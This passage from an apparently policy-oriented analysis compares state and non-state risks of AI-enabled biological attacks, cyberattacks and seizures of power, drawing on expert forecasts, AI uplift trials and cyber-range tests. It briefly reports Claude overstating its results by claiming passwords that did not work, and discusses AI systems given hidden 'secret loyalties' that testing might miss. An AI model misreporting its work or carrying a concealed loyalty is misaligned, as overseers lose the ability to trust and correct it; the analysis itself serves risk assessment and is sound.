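*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) applies the older view to AI. It acknowledges that some states still have biological weapons programmes but suggests that groups like Aum Shinrikyo, or disturbed individuals, may be the greater risk because AI and biotechnology will spread the necessary tools. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation has objected to this kind of reasoning. It argues that scientific progress alone doesn't justify exaggerating the terrorist threat, since both state programmes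 and terrorists have found biological weapons very difficult to make and disperse.

### How much risk forecasters think AI adds

For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. The experts were better qualified than those in the tournament. More than three-quarters had doctorates, and 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory research.

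The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 at 0.3%. The institute then described 13 capabilities AI might gain and asked how each would change the estimate. The median rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus.

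In the influenza scenario, the experts thought the risk would fall from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and hard to trick, and if the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. These safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. They would do little to stop a government with its own DNA synthesisers and AI engineers, so the experts must have attributed most of the added risk to people without state backing. But the scenario was about non-experts, so that answer was likely from the start and doesn't show what the experts thought AI would add to state programmes.

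### What the early milestone does to the estimates

Most participants expected AI to match the top team of virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model matched it in April 2025, before the institute published the survey. AI had probably also reached another of the 13 milestones, performing strongly on long written questions about biological threats.

A forecaster who gives an estimate of 1.5% if AI passes this test is partly treating the test as a sign that AI has become useful in a real laboratory. If AI passes years early but is still not much use in the laboratory, the test was a worse sign than the forecaster assumed, and passing it does not justify raising the experts' estimate to 1.5%, five times the earlier figure.

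The institute's next survey suggests that this is roughly what happened. After o3 had passed the milestone, Parry and colleagues questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the Active Site trial with novices. The median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the definition was now slightly broader and included outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. When 65 of the 77 learned that AI had given the novices no measurable advantage on the core tasks, their median fell to 0.2%. Twenty-six of them lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them.

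The figures come from different panels, so they don't show individual experts changing their minds. The 0.3% figure should probably have risen somewhat after the milestone, because the 2025 experts' forecasts for 2028 assumed much slower AI progress. The early result is also more worrying as evidence about trained people, who can make better use of good written advice than the novices could.

The forecasters underestimated AI's progress on the virology test by at least five years, but overestimated what AI would do in the laboratory.

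| Share of novices finishing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median prediction | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median prediction | 30% | 40% |
| All respondents' median prediction | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The people who knew most about the laboratory work made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how long it took them to learn. The groups were small, so the superforecasters' advantage might not appear in another trial. The 15 respondents with the most accurate predictions also gave lower estimates of outbreak risk than the group as a whole. Their estimates were 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards.

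Respondents still thought a larger effect in a later trial would justify a higher estimate of the risk. Their median estimate of the chance of an outbreak would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI succeeded and only 5% of those without it did, and to 1.3% if half of the novices succeeded. They didn't expect either result soon, and predicted that 7% of novices with AI would succeed in a 2026 trial and 11% in a 2030 one. Those two predictions deserve little confidence, because forecasters badly misjudged the pace of AI progress on written tests.

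### A broader survey of AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey, a Delphi study of 272 AI experts run in late 2025. It went far beyond biology, covering 24 categories of risk. One category combined cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. The experts gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were, and 12% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. More experts named it among their three greatest worries than any other category.

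A 21% chance in five years is about 4.6% a year, some 15 times the 0.3% that the biology experts gave. Different definitions explain much of the gap. Saeri and colleagues defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so an expensive enough cyberattack would count even if it killed nobody. They also averaged the experts' answers, and a few very high answers can raise an average much more than a median.

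Saeri and colleagues say their percentages summarize expert beliefs and should not be treated as real-world frequencies. Because the category covers all attackers and many kinds of weapon, the percentages can't show whether states or non-state actors dominate. One participant expected cyberattacks from both to continue permanently.

### Why the estimates differ

Converting the main estimates to yearly rates shows how far apart they are.

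| Who answered | Event | Estimate | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022 | Biological attack with at least 100,000 deaths, by 2050 | 0.19 attacks | 0.7% |
| Biology and biosecurity experts in 2025 | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, in 2028 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Parry and colleagues' respondents, after the trial | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, in 2028 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
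| Lugar's experts in 2005 | Major biological attack by terrorists, within ten years | 20% | 2.2% |
| Saeri and colleagues' experts in 2025 | Catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks, by 2030 | 21% | 4.6% |

The highest rate is 23 times the lowest, but no two rows describe quite the same event. Lugar never said how many deaths counted as "numerous". The death threshold affects the ranking of attackers as well as the total. The tournament's experts put non-state actors ahead at 1,000 deaths, while the superforecasters put states well ahead at 100,000. The forum post puts non-state actors ahead for catastrophes that kill a substantial fraction of humanity. States may lead only at the middle threshold, but no single group gave usable answers at all three, so the ranking may have changed because the forecasters disagreed.

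A longer time horizon gives AI more time to change who can attack. A forecast for 2028 mostly concerns people who are already close to being able to attack, such as state scientists and a few trained individuals. The forum post has no end date and assumes attackers will eventually have substantial help from AI. But the superforecasters didn't expect the danger to keep rising. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, their forecasts for an engineered pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity imply a risk of 0.04% a year until 2030, 0.06% from 2030 to 2050 and 0.05% after that.

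The historical record can favour states or non-state groups, depending on what a forecaster counts. Forecasters who count only attacks since 1900 that killed at least 1,000 people find one, by Japan, while those who count recent attempts find mainly Aum Shinrikyo and the anthrax letters. The tournament's teams argued about what to count, and about older cases such as the siege of Caffa in 1346, when besiegers are said to have thrown plague victims' bodies over the walls, and the colonial use of smallpox against Indigenous peoples. Most forecasters counted only events that would have met the question's definition, which gave them a rate of zero for everything except the smaller state attacks.

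The forecasts were much higher than that record would suggest. At the past rate of one state attack in 122 years, about 0.23 would occur in the next 28, but the superforecasters expected one and the experts 1.4. No non-state attack occurred in those 122 years. A standard rule of thumb is that if something hasn't happened in n years, its yearly rate is probably below 3/n, which here means at most 0.7 attacks by 2050, fewer than either group predicted. Participants must therefore have relied mostly on the belief that technology will make attacks easier. Most of the teams did say that it would let more people make dangerous pathogens.

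Participants also disagreed about whether biological weapons would be useful to an attacker. Many thought the weapons had little strategic value because nobody can aim them and other weapons kill more reliably. Others replied that a state without nuclear arms might want one as a deterrent, or that an attacker might find a way to make its own side immune. This disagreement probably affects forecasts about states more than forecasts about terrorists, because a general would want a weapon that spared his own troops, which wouldn't matter to someone who wanted to kill everyone.

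Expectations about AI differ partly because people were asked at different times. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its forecasts can't reflect the models that have caused most of the recent concern. Those models might have led participants to raise their estimates for lone actors more than for states, since amateurs have more to gain from advice. Some might also have lowered their estimates after seeing the results of the trial with novices. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) called for this kind of evidence, with precise accounts of how AI would lead to physical harm and properly controlled experiments. But there is still no comparable trial with experienced scientists, so forecasters have to guess how much AI would help a state.

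The choice of participants also affects the estimates. The tournament's organisers recruited some experts through groups that study existential risk, and told a reader that these experts were probably more worried than typical attendees of a global health security conference. Lugar chose people he knew or admired, many of whom had spent their careers on weapons proliferation. Boddie's panel was entirely American, and might have ranked state attacks differently if it had included Ukrainians or South Koreans. Superforecasters have less of a professional stake in the answer, but nobody knows whether their skill at short-range questions extends to unprecedented events decades away.

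Finally, forecasters may differ over whether an AI can be the attacker. The forum post leaves this possibility out but says it might exceed all the human sources combined. If it made up half of the total, the non-state share would drop from 80% to 40%, but the ratio of non-state to state risk would stay the same. Saeri and colleagues have one category for harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon, and another for dangerous AI capabilities that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. Their experts gave the two almost the same chance of catastrophe, 21.0% and 21.5%, but the categories overlap, so adding them would count some disasters twice. The tournament's definition of a non-state actor does not make clear whether an AI acting alone would count as one.

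### What each estimate implies for prevention

The value of deterrence depends heavily on which estimate is used. Halving the number of deliberate state attacks would remove 40% of the expected attacks with at least 100,000 deaths according to the superforecasters' medians, but less than 1.5% of the risk according to the forum post's figures. A government that believed the superforecasters would concentrate on attributing attacks, making credible threats of punishment and avoiding wars between major powers. One that believed the forum post would fund DNA order screening, restrictions on what AI models will help with, and intelligence work against small groups. Its policy on state programmes would mostly aim to make them safer, better guarded and fewer, since accidents and unauthorised releases account for most of the risk the post attributes to them.

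The 2025 survey supports safeguards on AI and DNA, because the experts thought these could remove most of the risk that AI adds, leaving a risk of about 0.4% a year, close to the level before AI made any difference. The remaining risk includes accidents, state attacks and attacks by people who are already skilled, so reducing it would take better laboratory safety, control over insiders and the means to contain an outbreak.

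Parry and colleagues' results suggest that repeated laboratory trials could serve as a warning system. Their respondents have already said how much more worried they would be if novices using AI began to succeed in such trials, so a government could decide now how it would respond to each level of worry. The trials would not detect AI's help to a state programme unless some of them used trained scientists.

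The estimates from Saeri and colleagues are too broad to justify focusing funding on defences against one class of attacker. The experts assigned most of the responsibility for acting to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI, and thought that practical precautions would remove nearly half of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks.

In the older surveys, experts didn't always think it best to intervene with the most likely attacker. Lugar's experts worried more about nuclear attacks by terrorists than by governments, but their most common first priority was securing and dismantling weapons and materials in the former Soviet Union. Boddie's experts also worried most about non-state attackers, and 51 of the 59 said there should be a line that research on biological threats must not cross, though few could say where it was.

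## Whether the answer changes for cyberattacks and seizures of power

Biological attacks are so rare that most claims about them are extrapolations. Cyberattacks happen every day and coups happen most years, so there is much more evidence about who carries them out and what punishment follows. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 attempted coups since 1950, about half of them successful. The four factors from the risk models (the number of actors, their intent, their capability and the severity of a success) apply to both cyberattacks and seizures of power, but they point to different actors in each case.

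### Many cyberattacks, little wish to kill

A high rate of cyberattacks doesn't mean that many people intend to cause mass death.

| | Number | Intent to cause mass death | Capability | Usual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | Few | Low outside war | Highest | Spying, theft, sabotage |
| Criminals | Very many | Almost none | Good and rising | Lost money, disrupted services |
| Terrorists and lone actors who want mass death | Very few | High | Poor so far | Very little |

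Criminals want money, and a victim has to survive to pay a ransom. Governments mostly want secrets, or a hidden foothold they could use in a war. *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, predicts that AI probably won't change what hostile actors want but will very likely make them faster and more efficient. If so, AI will affect the comparison between states and non-state groups mainly by changing what each is able to do.

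States launch cyberattacks against each other all the time, unlike biological attacks, but keep the damage below the level that would start a war. In the deterrence inequality, the punishment for an ordinary intrusion is small, usually sanctions, criminal charges or a few expelled diplomats, so even a modest gain makes the attack worthwhile. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports that the NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, and believed that about three-quarters were linked to states.

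States have more reason to hold back from a cyberattack that would kill thousands than from a lesser one. NATO has declared that a serious cyberattack could trigger its collective defence clause, as an armed attack would. In 2024 American agencies warned that hackers working for the Chinese government had hidden in the networks of US infrastructure, ready to disrupt it in a crisis. China denies this. If the agencies are right, China has the capability and is holding back, much as most states have done with biological weapons.

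### Who did it, and whether that matters

Tracing a cyberattack can take months. In June 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, including some in Russia, and did damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. The American and British governments didn't publicly blame the Russian military until the following February, and Russia denied responsibility. Attackers can also plant false clues. When Russian military hackers disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics, they made the attack look like North Korea's work.

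Attribution was much faster after hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. The FBI named North Korea two days later, according to Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. The hackers had been preparing for months. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that the breach began in June.

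Acting quickly helped recover some of the money. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, cites security experts who said about $3 billion had been frozen within days. But the FBI had already blamed North Korea for a $1.4 billion theft in 2025, which evidently didn't deter it. Suspected North Korean hackers have taken more than $13 billion since 2021 and account for almost 90% of this year's losses from cryptocurrency hacks. A government already under heavy sanctions has little more to fear from being named. Better attribution can deter only if somebody is willing and able to impose a serious punishment, and nobody has found one that deters North Korea from theft.

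AI could make cyberattacks harder to attribute. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports an FBI warning that criminals and state-sponsored groups are using the same AI hacking software. Their attacks might then look alike, leaving investigators less able to recognise a group by its habits.

### What AI has changed

The strongest evidence about capability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with good security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the simulation with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. OpenAI's two newest large models compromised the network without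 human help in every run they finished.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

Progress has been very fast. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier AISI network, though it succeeded in only three of ten attempts.

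The test was easier than a real attack would be. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which ordinary users can't do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A vigilant company might have caught the intrusion. Even so, the model did the whole job itself, unlike in the biology tests. In the Active Site trial, the AI gave advice and the novices still had to do the laboratory work, mostly without success. An attacker with money for computing but no skill faces no equivalent obstacle in a cyberattack.

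That should help weak attackers most, relative to what they could do before. A government that already employs hundreds of good hackers gains speed and scale, but someone who employs none would get nearly all their capability from the model, provided they can find one that doesn't refuse their requests. The NCSC expects most threat groups to adapt commercial and open-source models in the period to 2027, and thinks capable open-source releases probably make this easier. In 2025, models that anyone could download trailed the best ones by six to ten months on cyber tasks. AISI found that the gap had since narrowed, but warned that this didn't predict whether open models would match the latest jumps in capability. If they do, criminals might have a model comparable to Astra, without its safeguards, by late 2027 or sooner.

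Current attacks are less impressive. So far, AI has made familiar attacks cheaper and more frequent. On 24 November the NCSC described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, typically with cheap open models or resold access to commercial ones. Martin reports that the agency found these attackers exploited no new weaknesses, that their activity was easy to detect, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of it. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that earlier that month, experts had not yet seen a rise in exploitation to match the surge in newly discovered software flaws. The NCSC's technology chief for architecture expects attackers to benefit more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet reliable.

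States are also using commercial AI. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few important decisions. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work. Outside researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence to check its account. The case suggests that safeguards on commercial models matter against states as well as amateurs, since a well-resourced government apparently found an American company's model worth using, and the company was able to watch it and cut it off.

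AI seems to have played a smaller part in the Binance theft. The hackers relied heavily on deceiving people, including with a fake job interview, and the security firm Elliptic thought they had laundered the money using ordinary automation under human supervision rather than an AI agent. The theft is therefore weak evidence of uplift from AI, though it is good evidence of what a determined state can do.

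### Could a cyberattack cause mass death?

None of these incidents is known to have killed anyone, but cyberattacks do sometimes kill, mostly by disrupting hospitals. *Hacked to Pieces?* (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, 2023) estimates that ransomware attacks on American hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Criminals carried out many attacks over those years, yet a single bombing could kill as many people.

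A long power cut could more plausibly kill a very large number of people. When Russian hackers cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine in 2015, engineers restored it within hours. The Texas winter storm of February 2021 is a better guide to what a longer failure could do. More than four million homes and businesses lost power, many for days in freezing weather, and the state's official count was 246 deaths. It would take about 400 such disasters to kill 100,000 people. The comparison is crude, because deaths would rise steeply if water, food and medicine ran out, but to cause that, an attacker would have to keep the power off for weeks while thousands of engineers tried to restore it.

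AI may be getting closer to the necessary skills. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten tries. NCSC's *Cyber chief* reports a warning that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But disabling a country's grid for a month is much harder than taking over one simulated plant. A government preparing for war can gain access to many systems in advance and combine the cyberattack with missiles, so states still seem most likely to carry out a cyberattack that kills on a very large scale. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei ranks cyberattacks below biology as a danger because they are much less likely to kill on that scale and defenders have a better chance of keeping up.

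Cyberattacks could also lead to catastrophe indirectly. Greig quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy director of the FBI, saying that North Korea uses stolen money to fund weapons of mass destruction. About $3.3 billion of the Binance money had not been frozen by early November, some 40 times what Iraq is thought to have spent on its biological programme. But nobody has shown that any of it will go to biological weapons, and Iraq mainly lacked expertise, so the money matters less than it might seem. A criminal or terrorist who broke into a military network during a crisis could also be mistaken for an enemy state. That could start a war, as could an attack staged to frame a nuclear power.

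The case that criminals rival states is much stronger when harm is measured in money or disruption, and a threshold that counts financial losses, like the one Saeri and colleagues used, could include some criminal attacks. The wide spread of AI-enabled hacking skill raises the risk of mass death less than one might expect, because most people who gain that skill don't want to kill anyone.

### Seizing power with AI

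Amodei treats destruction and the seizure of power as separate dangers. He worries about individuals and small groups mainly because they could cause destruction, and about large, established organisations because they could seize power. The tools he fears they could use to do so are swarms of autonomous weapons, surveillance of everyone, tailored propaganda and AI that is better than any human at strategy. Most of these need huge amounts of computing, and some need factories or an army. He lists the Chinese Communist Party first among those who might seize power, followed by democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies with large data centres, and AI companies. He admits that including AI companies is awkward because he runs one.

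Seizing a country has always required other people's help. Soldiers have to obey and officials have to turn up for work. If enough of them refuse, the attempt collapses, as it did in Moscow in August 1991 when troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check in three ways.

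A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to him. Someone who helps build those systems could give them a secret loyalty, which testing might not detect and which might pass to later models that the systems help train. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while their rivals had nothing comparable. All three depend on access that a terrorist cell doesn't have, so the most likely plotters are political leaders, senior officers and the heads of AI companies.

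This argument assumes AI systems more capable than any army uses today. Armies still rely on human soldiers, and no coup has yet worked this way. Past coups are also limited evidence, because most took place in poor or unstable countries, while most advanced AI belongs to rich ones. But secret loyalties are a reason not to wait for better evidence, because someone could plant them years before an army came to depend on the systems, and by the time anyone saw the result, it would be too late to remove them.

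An existing dictatorship could use the same tools without a coup. Amodei points out that autocrats have had to rely on people to carry out their orders, and that people have limits to the cruelty they will commit. Machines might not have those limits. This is probably the most serious argument for treating states as the main danger, since it concerns governments that already have the motive.

### Why foreign retaliation does little at home

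A government usually risks much less by turning on its own people than by attacking another country, whose army or allies may retaliate. In 1994 extremists who controlled Rwanda's government organised the killing of at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, and the UN Security Council responded in the first weeks by withdrawing most of its peacekeepers. Under the Khmer Rouge, between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians died from 1975 to 1979. Vietnam overthrew the regime, but mainly because the Khmer Rouge kept raiding Vietnamese territory, and many governments went on recognising the deposed leaders at the United Nations.

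In the inequality, the gain is large because a leader may be fighting for his position or his life. The expected punishment from abroad is small, and close to zero for a country with nuclear weapons. Blowback is also very unlikely, since cameras and drones don't spread the way a virus does. The restraints on such leaders have been mostly domestic, such as the risk of mutiny, strikes, elections and courts, and AI directly threatens those restraints.

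Foreign governments would have more reason to act if they thought a rival was about to gain power over them as well. Amodei considers whether nuclear weapons would prevent that, and worries that AI could weaken their deterrent effect, for example by helping to find submarines or attacking the satellites that detect launches.

A coup is hard to classify as state or non-state misuse. A president who cancels elections is acting for a state. A company founder who takes over a government starts as a non-state actor and becomes the state if he succeeds, so any killing that follows would be state killing. The distinction works fairly well for biological attacks but poorly for coups, where it makes more sense to ask who controls the AI.

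### Should the harms be added together?

Many people would object to putting these harms in the same total as pandemics. There is no agreed way to convert loss of freedom into a number of deaths, so the result would depend mostly on the conversion rate chosen.

Suppose, with invented figures, that biological attacks by states cause 1,000 expected deaths a year and those by non-state actors cause 4,000. Suppose also that there is a 0.1% chance each year that a regime uses AI to take complete control of 100 million people for 30 years, killing a million of them. If each death counts as 40 lost years of life, and each year a person lives under the regime counts as some fraction of a lost year, the states' share of the total expected years lost is as follows.

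| What counts | Harm from states, in deaths | Total | States' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological attacks only | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20% |
| Plus the regime's killings | 2,000 | 6,000 | 33% |
| Plus repression, at 5% of a year | 5,750 | 9,750 | 59% |
| Plus repression, at 20% of a year | 17,000 | 21,000 | 81% |

The last two rows rest on the same facts about AI, weapons and governments, and differ only in what counts as harm. States dominate overwhelmingly if you think life under the regime is a fifth worse, but they don't dominate if you count only deaths.

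The objection holds for the loss of freedom but not for the million deaths. An estimate of mass death from AI misuse should count people killed by a regime just as it counts people killed by an epidemic, because leaving them out would make states look safer than they are. The repression should be reported separately, as the number of people affected and for how long.

The remedies for cyberattacks and seizures of power can conflict. Restricting the strongest models to a few trusted organisations makes it harder for a lone attacker to use them, but it gives those organisations something close to the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear. They would rather have several independent bodies share the most dangerous capabilities, with outside audits to look for secret loyalties. However, each extra body with access is another place from which a spy or an angry employee could steal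 a model.
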